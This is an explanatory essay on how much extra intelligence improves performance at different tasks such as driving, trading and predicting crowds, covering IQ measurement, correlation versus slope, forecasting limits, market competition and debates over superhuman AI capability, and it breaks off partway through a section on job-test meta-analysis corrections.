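# How much intelligence helps at different tasks: driving, trading and predicting other people

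## The claim and the terms needed to test it

People who do well on intelligence tests tend to do better than others at school, at work and in many practical matters, but their advantage varies a good deal between activities. Some people argue that, past some ordinary level, extra intelligence adds almost nothing to certain activities and gets in the way of others. They can point to three examples. A brilliant driver may be no safer than an average one, because nearly all adults can learn to stay in their lane and keep a safe distance. A brilliant trader competes with other clever traders, so it is unclear how much of an advantage remains. And a brilliant person may be worse at guessing what a crowd will like than someone who thinks more like the crowd.

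The argument has no agreed originator, and the people who have made versions of it had different purposes. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of artificial intelligence, argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that the room for improvement above human performance varies by task. The economics newsletter Noahpinion says that the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman at mathematics but would sound like a fairly smart ordinary person when discussing where to get lunch or which films are best.

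The most useful term here is "marginal returns to intelligence", which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Economists speak of marginal returns to labour, land or capital. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei suggests asking of intelligence, "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" Using the term doesn't imply scepticism about the value of intelligence, since Amodei himself thinks it helps enormously with biological discovery.

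### General intelligence and the scores that stand for it

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman compared the performance of pupils at a village school in Berkshire, England, in six areas: classics, French, English, mathematics, telling musical pitches apart, and musical talent. Pupils who were good at French were, unsurprisingly, also good at Latin. Pupils with a better sense of pitch were also substantially better at mathematics, as Jones recounts in *Hive Mind*. Later researchers have repeatedly found the same pattern, that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The common factor behind this pattern is called general intelligence, or *g*.

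In practice, *g* is an average of many test scores, weighted to capture as much as possible of what the tests have in common. Jones estimates that it accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences between people on a modern IQ test. That is a lot for one number, but it leaves at least half unexplained. An employer who only needs someone to solve equations would benefit from asking for more than the overall score.

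In *g Theory*, Gottfredson, a sociologist by training and a firm defender of the concept, describes *g* as a general capacity for processing information, used in reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience. She calls it a strictly cognitive trait, not an emotional, social or physical one. She compares its benefits to a tailwind, weak in some parts of life and strong in others, and expects the biggest advantage in tasks that have a correct outcome, demand complex thinking and are done by one person alone. The three examples don't fit this description neatly, since driving is partly physical and guessing what other people like is partly social.

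*Why 'General Intelligence' Doesn't Exist* (2020), from Economics from the Top Down, argues that the word "general" is not justified because intelligence tests leave out artistic skill, whether visual, musical or written. It says this omission reflects everyday speech, in which a mathematician is "intelligent" and a musician "talented", rather than any scientific principle. Spearman's original list did include music. The objection is a fair warning about the word "general", but the skills that the tests do cover are still correlated. It is also a good reason to find out how much *g* matters at each task instead of assuming that it does.

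IQ is a test score used as a proxy for general intelligence. Test makers scale it so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average, is 15. About two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, within one standard deviation of the average, and about 95 percent score between 70 and 130. A person one standard deviation above average scores higher than about 84 percent of the population, whichever test they took. Researchers can therefore compare results across tests and ask how many fewer crashes, or how much more money, goes with each additional standard deviation of IQ.

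### The return to intelligence and the shapes it can take

The return to intelligence at a task is how much performance changes when intelligence rises by a given amount, other things equal. If *f*(*a*) is the average performance of people with ability *a*, the return at that level is the derivative *f*′(*a*), which is the slope of the curve when performance is plotted against ability. Unless the curve is a straight line, its slope varies, so "the return to intelligence in trading" has no single value, and one has to specify whose intelligence is rising and from what level.

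The curve might rise steadily, so that every extra 15 points of IQ brings the same improvement. It might rise to a threshold and then flatten. The best-known proposal of this kind, described in *Threshold-like associations as a function of disturbance*, is that intelligence aids creative potential up to an IQ of about 120 and makes no difference above that. The curve might be steep only at the top, so that performance differs far more between very bright and exceptional people than between average and fairly bright people. Or it might rise and then fall. Gladstone and Barrett (2023), in *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability*, suggest that the stock market could produce this last shape if people of low ability stay out and miss the gains while people of high ability grow overconfident and trade too much. They offer this as a possibility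 to test, and their data do not measure trading.

Those data do show that the relationship between ability and outcome can take different shapes within one group of people. Gladstone and Barrett used a British study that follows people born in a single week of 1970, who took eight mental tests at age 10 and reported their finances at 46. Savings rose with childhood ability, and rose faster towards the top, although this steepening was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for household income. Debt rose with ability up to 0.8 standard deviations above average, an IQ of roughly 112, and then fell.

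### A minimum, a further benefit, a harm

People arguing about whether intelligence "matters" for a task often confuse three questions: whether the task requires a minimum level of intelligence, whether more helps beyond that minimum, and whether more can hurt. The answers are largely independent.

Every task trivially requires some minimum ability. As Barack and Jaegle (2022) remark in *Extended Intelligence*, a rock does not play tennis at all, rather than playing it extremely poorly. Some education researchers suspect that very difficult courses have a more substantial minimum. According to *Examining the Existence of Cognitive Thresholds in Highly Quantitative College Courses*, students below a certain level of ability may do badly in such courses even if they earn good grades elsewhere. If this is right, it still would not settle whether a student well above the minimum benefits from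 having more ability.

People more often confuse "no longer helps" with "starts to hurt". *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* describes the threshold idea about creativity as the view that the positive relation between intelligence and creativity either stops or turns negative beyond a certain level. These two claims need different evidence. To establish a plateau, researchers need enough people at the high end to show that the slope there is close to zero; failing to detect a slope in a small group is not enough. To establish a reversal, they need a range in which the slope is clearly negative, meaning that higher intelligence goes with worse performance.

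A curve fitted to scattered data will often bend down at the end even when there is no real reversal. Gladstone and Barrett therefore split their sample at the peak of the fitted curve, fitted a separate straight line to each part, and accepted a hump only if the first line clearly rose and the second clearly fell. Total debt passed this test. Each additional standard deviation of ability went with about £1,061 more debt below the peak and about £1,322 less above it. The ratio of debt to income had also looked like a hump, but it failed because neither slope differed reliably from zero. Even for total debt, the evidence is not overwhelming, because the downward slope was only just significant (*p* = .043) and the split point was chosen using the same data.

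The debt curve also shows why we need to define good performance before we speak of a reversal. The researchers left out mortgages and card balances that people pay off each month, and treated the remaining debt as a sign of poor financial decisions. By that measure, the fall in debt among the highest scorers is an improvement. The odd part is that debt rose with intelligence among lower scorers. One possible reason is that people with the lowest scores have less access to credit and so fewer chances to misuse it.

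Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, analysed the education, work, health and social lives of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. They found no level beyond which higher ability stopped being useful, and no sign that it did harm. This makes it hard to believe that high intelligence is a drawback in life as a whole. It is much weaker evidence about any one narrow task, because a career is made up of thousands of tasks and people are free to avoid the ones they do badly.

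### Arriving safely and beating the others

Driving home without a crash is an absolute task, because one driver's success doesn't make another's less likely. If everyone drove better, everyone would be safer. Beating the market is a relative task. The market's return is the average of what all investors earn, so before costs, an investor can beat it only if others earn less than it.

The difference changes what a return to intelligence means. AI Impacts lists competitive tasks among those with a lot of room above human performance, because a small improvement can decide who wins and stays valuable for as long as the opponent keeps competing. In the same essay, AI Impacts concedes that this resembles having no room at all, because if all sides improve together, nobody ends up better off. A single trader who became much cleverer might grow rich, but if every trader became cleverer by the same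 amount, they might all earn the same as before. The comparison group also matters, since an IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above the average for the general public but may be nothing special on the trading floor of a firm that hires mathematicians.

Most real activities mix the two kinds. An investor who buys a share of the whole market earns the average return without outwitting anyone, while racing drivers compete at the ordinary skills of driving. Guessing what a crowd will like is unusual in another way, because the crowd itself determines the right answer. Sometimes its members are also guessing about one another, as in the newspaper contest described by the economist John Maynard Keynes, in which readers tried to pick the faces that other readers would pick.

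### Why a correlation is not a slope

Most of the evidence on intelligence and performance comes as correlations, numbers between −1 and 1 that express how closely two things go together. A correlation is not the return to intelligence. For a straight-line relation the two are connected by a simple formula:

slope = correlation × (spread of performance ÷ spread of ability)

where each spread is a standard deviation. Take two invented tasks in which one standard deviation of ability adds 10 points to the average score. If scores on one task have a standard deviation of 20, the correlation is 0.5. If luck scatters the scores on the other so widely that their standard deviation is 100, the correlation is 0.1. Intelligence is worth the same 10 points in both.

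In the British study, the correlation between childhood ability and savings was only .13, but the fitted slope at average ability was about £13,500 per standard deviation of ability, in a sample whose average savings were about £37,000. The slope can be this large despite the small correlation because savings vary hugely between households. Luck also plays a large part in markets and road accidents, so a small correlation in either may go with a worthwhile benefit.

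Correlations also shrink when a sample contains only similar people. In the first invented task, halving the spread of ability, as an employer might do by hiring only bright applicants, lowers the correlation from 0.5 to about 0.28, although the slope stays the same. Correlations can be even more misleading when the relation is curved. *The Search for Personality–Intelligence Relations* points out that where one personality trait is best in moderation, a sample from only part of the range could show a positive correlation with ability, a negative one, or none. In the British data, card debt had a correlation of just .05 with ability, but the predicted share of people carrying such debt rose from 24 percent at two standard deviations below average ability to 41 percent at the average, then fell to 34 percent at two above.

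Another mistake is to confuse how intelligent people are at each level of pay with how much people earn at each level of intelligence, which is the return to intelligence. "The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners", a study of Swedish men covered in PsyPost's *More intelligent individuals earn more money overall*, describes a plateau in intelligence at high levels of pay. If luck and charm also raise pay, the top earners will include many people with a great deal of both and only moderately high ability, even if every extra point of IQ still raises pay. HeraldNet's column *Studies are showing that IQ doesn’t guarantee wealth* looks at income by IQ in Finland, where income does not decline among people with the very highest IQs.

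The claim also includes the condition "other things equal". *The Six Challenges for Personality, Intelligence, Cognitive Skills, and Life Outcomes Research* criticizes most studies in the field for showing that intelligence predicts an outcome without explaining how. Clever people may also be richer, healthier or better schooled, and any of these could explain the outcome. Statistical adjustment helps, but it can also remove part of the effect of intelligence. When Gladstone and Barrett adjusted for family background, household circumstances and current income, the savings slope fell from about £13,500 to about £6,200. If ability raises savings partly by raising income, the smaller figure leaves out part of the benefit. They chose not to adjust for education and employment for this reason.

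### Minds outside the human range

All of these measurements come from people, mostly those of near-average intelligence. Gottfredson notes that intelligence tests discriminate best between IQs of 70 and 130, and that scores show how a person compares with a group, not what the person can do. An IQ of 300 would be more than 13 standard deviations above average, which is too extreme for any human population to contain an example. Nobody knows what quantity such a score would measure, even though it looks like an amount of intelligence.

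A curve drawn through the human range therefore gives little guidance outside it. A steady rise up to 130 could flatten at 150, or a flat line could turn upwards. AI Impacts imagines mathematical problems graded by difficulty, with several people able to solve those at level 9 and no one able to solve those at level 10. A study of people attempting level 10 would find zero return to intelligence, but that finding would be useless for predicting the performance of a mind that could solve those problems.

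It is also doubtful that other minds lie on the same axis. The writer Richard Hanania, in *Pinker on alignment and intelligence*, suggests that long arguments in defence of *g* may have primed people to imagine a single linear scale running across species. Barack and Jaegle go further, arguing that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its surroundings, so comparisons across very different agents are at best challenging. Even if that view is too strong, comparisons are hard to interpret when agents differ in more than intelligence. The AI system that Amodei imagines is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, but it also works at ten to a hundred times human speed and runs as millions of copies. If it traded better than any person, we could not tell from that result alone how much of the advantage came from intelligence and how much from speed or the number of copies.

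## Why the benefit of intelligence should differ between tasks

Extra intelligence can stop helping at a task for several reasons. People may already do the task almost perfectly, chance may decide most of the outcome, something other than intelligence may be in short supply, or rivals may have already taken the easy gains. The reason matters because some of these limits leave much more room for a clever person than they seem to.

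### Ceilings

Noughts and crosses has a ceiling, a level of performance that no amount of intelligence can exceed. A player who has learned a few simple rules never loses, so two such players always draw. A genius might set better traps for a careless opponent but could not beat a competent one.

*The Power of Intelligence*, a section of AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, contrasts easy tasks like noughts and crosses with tasks so hard that even a superintelligence would do them badly. Performance barely changes as intelligence rises in both cases, but people do almost perfectly at the easy tasks and poorly at the hard ones. Ordinary driving seems closer to the easy kind, while guessing whether a share will rise tomorrow seems closer to the hard kind.

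It is hard to tell from human performance alone how far away the ceiling is. When a computer first beat the world chess champion in 1997, an extra pawn would have been enough to give the human the advantage. The computers' lead has since grown to about 2.4 pawns, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* The best human players must therefore be at least that far short of perfect play, and nobody could have measured this gap before chess computers existed.

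Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, gives driving as an example of a task that a more intelligent human would probably do no better. Bennett treats intelligence as the ability to learn a general rule from few examples. Some rules that perform a task correctly are narrow and cover little beyond the required responses, while others are broad and also apply to many further situations. Bennett defines the task's "utility of intelligence" as the difference in breadth between the broadest correct rule and the narrowest. If there is no difference, skill at finding broad rules does not help with the task. This is a reasonable way to make the idea precise, but Bennett offers the driving example as an intuition and does not calculate its utility.

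Performance can also look closer to the ceiling than it is. Suppose one person succeeds at a task 99% of the time and another 99.99% of the time. The difference is less than one percentage point, and in a test of 50 attempts both would probably look nearly perfect. Over 1,000 attempts, however, the first person fails about ten times on average, while the second has a 90% chance of never failing. When people repeat a task thousands of times and one failure can kill, it is more useful to compare failure rates, which here differ by a factor of 100. Higher intelligence may not lower the failure rate, though, because the remaining failures may come from tiredness, drink or other people's mistakes.

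### Irreducible uncertainty

Most outcomes cannot be fully predicted from the available information, however well anyone uses it. This irreducible uncertainty limits how accurate forecasts can be, but a worked example suggests that skill can still be useful even where that limit is low.

Suppose that the best possible forecast of a share's daily move has a correlation of 0.1 with the actual move. Such a forecast accounts for only 1% of the variance in the moves (0.1 squared), and the other 99% is noise that no genius could remove. A less able forecaster, using the same information less well, achieves a correlation of 0.05. If the forecast and the move are jointly normal with averages of zero, the chance that a forecast with correlation ρ gets the direction right is

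½ + arcsin(ρ) ÷ π

This comes to about 53.2% for the best forecast and 51.6% for the weaker one. Over a single day, nobody could tell either from a coin toss. The table shows how each forecast would do over many independent, equal-sized bets on the direction.

| Number of bets | Best forecast: average wins minus losses | Weaker forecast: average wins minus losses | Standard deviation due to luck |
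|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 250 | 16 | 8 | 16 |
| 25,000 | 1,594 | 796 | 158 |

The average surplus grows in proportion to the number of bets, but the variation due to luck grows only with the square root of that number. After 250 bets, the best forecaster could easily be behind. After 25,000, the expected surplus of about 1,600 wins is ten times the standard deviation, so losing overall is practically impossible. Skill can therefore have a large total benefit over many bets even when it can help only a little on each one.

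This result depends heavily on the bets being independent. A trader could make 25,000 bets in a year by betting on 100 shares on each of 250 days, but shares tend to rise and fall together. If the results of any two bets made on the same day had a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation would rise from 158 to about 520. The best forecaster's expected surplus would still be three times the standard deviation, but the bets would be equivalent to only about 2,300 independent ones.

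Because of trading costs, a small difference in skill can also determine whether trading is worth doing at all. If a share's daily moves have a standard deviation of 2%, the best forecast earns an average of about 0.16% per bet and the weaker one about 0.08%. If trading costs 0.1% per bet, the better forecaster makes money on average and the other loses it.

### Predictive efficiency

Another way to compare tasks is to ask how much a forecaster has to keep track of in return for each bit of foresight. This idea comes from computational mechanics, a field that studies prediction using information theory. Information theory measures uncertainty, or entropy, in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Let X be everything the forecaster can observe and Y the outcome. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome beforehand, and H(Y|X) is what remains after the forecaster has made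 perfect use of X, which is the irreducible part. The predictable part is the difference between them:

E = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

All observations that lead to the same forecast form one group. To make the best forecast, the forecaster only has to know the current observation's group. The entropy of the groups, C, is the average number of bits needed to specify the group. Predictive efficiency is the ratio E/C.

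For example, suppose you toss a fair coin 100 times, then toss a second coin whose chance of heads equals the proportion of heads in those tosses (53% if 53 were heads). The order of the tosses doesn't matter, so the groups are the 101 possible numbers of heads, and specifying the right one takes about 4.4 bits on average. But the count is nearly always close to 50, so knowing it reduces the uncertainty about the last toss by only about 0.007 bits. The predictive efficiency is therefore less than 0.002. People who believe that archaeology and long-range political forecasting are like this conclude that even great expertise in them improves predictions very little.

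The conclusion needs some care, because even this weak forecast would make a gambler rich. The correlation between the proportion of heads and the final toss is 0.1, the same as for the best share forecast. In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, showed that a gambler who bets at even odds on a fair event, and always stakes the best fraction of their money, can double it on average once every 1/E bets, which here is about 140. The ratio also leaves out how difficult the thinking is. Counting heads takes 4.4 bits of memory and no great intelligence, while a coded message may be fully predictable to anyone with a short key but take a genius to crack without it. Predictive efficiency measures how much storage a good forecast requires, but the return to intelligence depends more on how hard it is to find the right thing to store.

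### Missing inputs

Intelligence may also be of little use because another input is missing, like the planes for the pilots in the earlier example. A clever furniture remover may think of using a trolley, but somebody still has to be strong enough to lift the piano onto it. In the simplest model, performance equals whichever input is scarcer, so once data or strength is the limit, extra intelligence does nothing. If performance instead depends on intelligence multiplied by data, extra intelligence still helps when data is scarce, but it helps more as data increases.

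People most often mention data as the missing input. Noahpinion quotes the writer Clifford Sosin, who describes intelligence as filling the space between known facts. A smarter reasoner fills the gaps better but does not produce new facts. Some knowledge is also scattered among people who could not write it down. Noahpinion's example is the German company Zeiss, whose mirrors for chipmaking machines depend on many small tricks that different employees use, often without realizing it. A brilliant outsider could not work out these tricks from a blueprint.

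Learners also need feedback. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reproduces a 1992 list by the psychologist James Shanteau of fields in which experts perform well or badly. Weather forecasters, livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters perform well, while court judges, personnel selectors, clinical psychologists and stockbrokers perform badly. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon find out whether they were right, whereas a personnel selector never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. The second group consists largely of people who predict markets or other people. Poor feedback may not be the only reason they perform badly, since the outcomes they predict may also be inherently less predictable. The list also does not compare more and less intelligent members of any profession.

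Time constraints are harder to get around. A five-year medical trial takes five years, however clever the doctors are. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) makes a similar point about AI systems that help build their successors. If each round of improvement takes a fixed time, capability can rise very fast but cannot become infinite by a finite date, however large the improvements become.

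Clever people can often get around a shortage of data, though, by running an experiment to collect more or by changing the task so that they need less. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern gives the example of warehouse robots, which may be worse than people at finding their way around but do well once someone has put markers on the floor. Gwern also repeats a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we shall predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. Measuring performance only on a fixed task would miss this benefit of intelligence.

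### Competition

In a market, traders compete for easy gains until none are left. If everyone can see that a £10 share is worth £12, buyers push the price up until the bargain is gone. Taken to its limit, this reasoning implies that prices already reflect all available information, so a brilliant investor can do no better than one who picks shares at random.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 why competition cannot go quite that far. Suppose that finding out about a company costs money or effort. If prices already revealed everything, nobody who paid for research could profit from it, so nobody would pay, and the information would never get into the prices. In their model, traders can either pay a cost *c* to learn something about an asset's value or try to infer it from the price. The price is an imperfect guide because it also moves for unrelated reasons,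 such as random changes in supply. Traders go on buying information until it is no longer worth the cost. At that point, if some traders are informed and some are not,

(uncertainty given only the price) ÷ (uncertainty given the information) = e^(2*ac*)

where uncertainty means the variance of the asset's value and *a* measures the traders' aversion to risk. The cheaper the information, the closer the ratio is to 1 and the less the price leaves to discover. But it reaches 1 only if the information is free.

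Research costs every trader in the model the same amount, so in equilibrium the informed are no better off than the uninformed after paying for it. If the cost varies between traders, intelligence matters, because someone who understands a set of accounts in an hour has a lower cost than someone who needs a week, and keeps the difference. The least able person who still finds research worthwhile gains almost nothing from it. Competition therefore reduces the profit from research without eliminating it, and the profit goes to people who are cleverer than the other researchers, who may all be very clever already.

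Competition can also make outcomes more random. Astral Codex Ten points out that professional sports leagues try to keep results unpredictable, because few people would watch a contest with an obvious winner. Salary caps and draft systems spread talent evenly between teams, so most matches are close. A forecaster's intelligence therefore matters less than it would in a league without such rules.

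### Whether experts are already near the limit

In April 2025, Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, published the essay "AI as Normal Technology". *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) summarizes its main argument as that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, the car and the internet. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there are few real-world cognitive tasks at which computers can far surpass people, as they have at chess. They make two separate claims about many other areas, that the "irreducible error" is high and that trained people are already close to it. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. In a later guide on their newsletter,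 also called AI as Normal Technology, they add that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the systems themselves, so better technical design cannot remove them.

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, makes a more general version of the claim in remarks that Noahpinion also quotes. He compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because a ball that is already nearly round can't be improved much. He grants that individual humans are not quite at the limit.

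Sotala answers that humans aren't necessarily particularly close to the limits of prediction. Forecasting records allow a rough check, and they show that the limit that seems to apply to sports doesn't apply to world events. A 2010 study that Daniel Reeves co-wrote found that prediction markets, where people bet on events, beat simple statistical models by only 3% for American football and 6% for film revenues, which suggests a nearby limit. Astral Codex Ten compares sports with geopolitical questions using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gives and what happens (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not). In sports, the markets improved on guessing 50% every time by 0.04 points, while professional forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting site that deals mostly with geopolitics, improved on it by 0.13.

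Astral Codex Ten also scores forecasters on a scale where an average person gets about 0 and perfect foresight about 100. Professional forecasters score about 35, and the best team, Samotsvety, 40 to 50. In 2010 a score of 35 might have looked like the limit. Nobody knows where the limit is, so the essay extrapolates from past advances, including the progress of chess programs after they overtook people, and gets 56, 65 or 85. If a prediction market gave an event a 50% chance and it then happened, forecasters with those scores would have given it 54%, 56% or 62% on average. These figures rest on loose analogies, but they suggest that a modest edge per question, like the one in the share example, is still possible over today's experts.

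Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about AI has not yet failed, but it is at risk of failing. *AI forecasting in 2026* finds that forecasting programs beat the public but still trail the best humans. Astral Codex Ten puts the best program at about 30, just short of the professionals and improving quickly. *AI is Not Normal Technology* counts forecasting among their predictions that have failed or soon will. If the programs level off at around 40, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about the limit.

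### Long-term strategy

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that the benefit of intelligence rises and then falls as people try to predict further ahead. An elaborate computer model easily beats a simple rule at predicting tomorrow's weather, but for a day several months from now it does no better than the historical average for that date. They cite Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, who advises concentrating on a "Goldilocks zone" of questions that are neither so easy that a rule of thumb is enough nor so hard that nothing helps. They expect that company and national strategy lie mostly beyond this zone, because they play out over years and depend on many people who are hard to predict. An AI engineer would therefore have a bigger advantage over its human counterpart than an AI chief executive would.

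The mathematics of chaotic systems supports the idea that intelligence should help more at some tasks than at others. In a chaotic system, the length of a useful forecast grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy of the measurements. If a small error in measuring today's weather doubles every two days, halving the error extends the useful forecast by only two days. Extending it by 20 days would require measurements about 1,000 times as accurate.

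Barak and Edelman's evidence about people is weaker. They use Swedish army test scores to compare men in different occupations. Doctors scored 1.2 standard deviations above average and lawyers and judges 0.9, compared with 0.7 for members of parliament and 0.6 for mayors. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85. Barak and Edelman argue that if the ability to process information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above average. But the army's scale runs from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so nobody can score more than two standard deviations above average. As with the Swedish top earners, the comparison also shows how intelligent people in a job are, not how much intelligence helps them do it. The same figures are even slight evidence that intelligence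 helps, because the average score of chief executives rises with the size of the company, from 0.4 standard deviations above average at the smallest firms to 0.6 and then 0.85.

Strategy also differs from one long forecast because a leader can adjust along the way. A sailor can cross an ocean by adjusting well each day, without knowing the wind three weeks ahead. If intelligence helps with each adjustment, it may greatly improve the final result, even though nobody could have predicted that result at the outset.

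### Small advantages that compound

*Complexity no Bar to AI* answers a related argument, that many important problems get so much harder as they grow that a smarter mind could solve only slightly larger ones. Gwern replies that even slight gains can have large consequences, particularly in competitions and over long sequences of decisions. Going by ratings, the best chess program of 2016 would score about 94% per game against Magnus Carlsen, the world champion, at his peak, and would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time. This treats a 94% score as a 94% chance of winning, which ignores draws, but an advantage in each game does grow over a match.

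The chess example starts from a big advantage, though, and playing five games helps less when the advantage is small. The chance of winning a match depends on both the size of the advantage and the number of games. A player who wins 55% of games wins a best-of-five match only 59% of the time, but a best-of-101 match about 84% of the time.

Gains that build on one another grow faster still. Someone who earns a 6% annual return instead of 5% ends up with 46% more money after 40 years. Gwern suggests that scientific output may work like this, because it depends on the product of several qualities, such as motivation, intelligence and creativity. If a project has ten stages and a researcher is 10% better at each, their output is about 2.6 times as large. This would explain how intelligence can have little visible effect on any one decision but be strongly related to how a person's life turns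 out.

Gains compound only if people can keep them and use them for the next step. An investor can reinvest a profit, but getting home safely gives a driver no advantage on the next trip. The benefit of good driving adds up only because the chance of a crash accumulates over the years.

### Whether more ability can hurt

In the examples so far, extra intelligence eventually stops helping. The claim about guessing what a crowd will like is stronger, since it implies that a clever person may do worse than an ordinary one. A simple objection is that the clever person can use any method the ordinary person can, plus some others, and so can always do at least as well by choosing the best.

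The statistician I. J. Good proved a related result in 1967. A lone decision-maker who can get information for free, and who uses it correctly, cannot lower their expected utility by looking at it before they act. In symbols, where *U* is the utility of action *a* and *s* is what the decision-maker learns,

E[max over *a* of E(*U* | *a*, *s*)] ≥ max over *a* of E(*U* | *a*)

The left side is the average result of choosing after looking, and the right side is the result of choosing without looking.

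Suppose a stallholder must decide each morning whether to sell ice cream or soup. Ice cream earns £100 on a warm day and nothing on a cold one. Soup earns £20 on a warm day and £80 on a cold one. If 60% of days are warm, ice cream earns £60 on average and soup £44, so without a forecast the stallholder should always sell ice cream. With a free forecast that is right on 80% of warm days and 80% of cold days, the stallholder can earn £76 on average by following it. The stallholder earns less by following the forecast on warm days when it predicts cold, but could ignore a forecast that was too inaccurate to help and still earn £60 on average.

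Good's result is about information, but better reasoning has much the same effect because it extracts more accurate signals from the same facts. So higher intelligence can go with worse performance only if one of his conditions fails. The clever person may have a wrong model of other people, thinking may use up time or effort needed elsewhere, or rivals may react to the person's ability.

Copying ordinary people requires knowing what they would do, and clever people may get this wrong by assuming that others think as they do. Griffiths (2019), in *Humans*, argues that a superintelligent system designed to help people would have to simulate minds much more limited than its own. It would have to account for the fact that people may want a cure for cancer even though they can't discover one. Griffiths faces a smaller version of this problem as a parent trying to work out what two young children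 want.

A model with invented numbers shows when this could cause a reversal. Two people guess how a crowd will rate a film out of 100. The ordinary guesser shares the crowd's taste and makes random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. The clever guesser's random errors are half as large, but their own rating is 5 points away from the crowd's. If the clever guesser mistakenly moves the guess halfway towards their own rating, their typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 2.7 points, worse than the ordinary guesser's 2. If they move it only a fifth of the way, their error is 1.4 points, which is better. A reversal therefore depends on how far clever people's tastes differ from the crowd's and how much they assume the crowd shares them. They could correct the mistake by looking at past ratings or asking a few ordinary filmgoers, so we should expect this kind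 of reversal mainly in one-off guesses without feedback, as when a player in a number-guessing game credits the other players with too many steps of reasoning.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the possible outcomes of real decisions multiply so quickly that no computer could evaluate them all. A person who tried would never act. But an approximate answer is often enough. According to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, programmers have found a route through 1,904,711 of the world's cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible, even though finding the exact shortest route is famously hard. The ability to think further is therefore not a disadvantage for a clever person who can stop thinking in time to act.

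People often think less as they become skilled. Sotala describes a firefighting lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire with little effect. Sensing that something was wrong, the lieutenant ordered everyone out just before the floor collapsed into a burning basement that nobody had known about. The lieutenant had not reasoned out the danger, but had noticed that the fire was too hot and too quiet for a kitchen fire. The time and effort that thinking takes could therefore explain why extra intelligence stops helping. But they explain why it would make performance worse only if clever people deliberate when they ought to act, or let their minds wander because the task bores them. Both could happen while driving, where a second's delay matters.

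**Rivals who react.** Even a person who reasons perfectly can do worse because others know they are able or well informed. Suppose a used car is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one is worth £8,000 to its owner and £10,000 to a buyer, and a bad one is worth £2,000 to its owner and £4,000 to a buyer. If neither side can tell which it is, they can trade at £6,000, and each gains £1,000 on average. If the owner can tell, and the buyer knows this, the buyer realises that the owner would never sell a good car for £6,000. The buyer concludes that any car on offer at that price is bad and refuses to pay more than £4,000, so only bad cars are sold. If they sell for £3,000, the owner gains £1,000 half the time, an average of £500, which is half the average gain when neither side could tell.

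The owner in this example can't escape by pretending to know nothing, because the buyer has no reason to believe it. If the owner had kept the expertise secret, they could have sold only the bad cars at £6,000 and gained £2,000 on average, so the harm comes entirely from the buyer's reaction. Traders can face the same problem, since anyone who suspects that the other side knows more will demand a better price or refuse to deal. Anonymous orders help to hide who is clever. A crowd choosing films or songs doesn't react to someone privately guessing its choices. If clever people are worse at that kind of guessing, the likely causes are a mistaken picture of the crowd and too much thinking, and they could learn to avoid both.

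## Test scores and performance across many jobs

Employers have produced the largest body of evidence that compares how much intelligence helps at many tasks on the same scale. Since the early twentieth century they have given mental tests to applicants or staff and compared the scores with how well people did their jobs, usually as rated by a supervisor. Personnel psychologists call the correlation between the two the test's validity. It allows a rough comparison between jobs as different as running an office and driving a lorry.

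### Averages and corrections

A study of a single workplace is a poor guide to how well test scores predict performance, because most such studies are small. Hunter and Hunter (1984), in *Validity and Utility of Alternative Predictors of Job Performance*, cite a review of more than 1,500 studies with an average of 68 workers each. If a hiring method had a true correlation of .11 with performance in every workplace, chance alone would scatter the results of studies this size between about −.25 and +.47, and only 14% would be statistically significant. The psychologist Edwin Ghiselli, who spent decades collecting such studies, treated the scatter as real and concluded that tests worked in some workplaces but not in others.

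In a meta-analysis, researchers gather every study they can find, express each result as a correlation and average the correlations, usually giving larger studies more weight. They then work out how much the results would vary by chance. If the results vary more than that, the researchers sort the studies into groups, such as types of job, and compare the averages.

The average will still be too low if the ratings are unreliable. When two supervisors rate the same workers, their ratings typically have a correlation of only about .60, so part of each rating reflects the supervisor's own quirks. To estimate the correlation with accurately measured performance, researchers use the formula

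corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √reliability

which turns an observed .28 into .36.

The other common correction is for range restriction, the shrinking of a correlation when the people hired are more alike in ability than those who applied. If *r* is the correlation among employees and *U* is the spread of scores among applicants divided by the spread among employees, the standard correction is

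corrected correlation = *Ur* ÷ √(1 + (*U*² − 1)*r*²)

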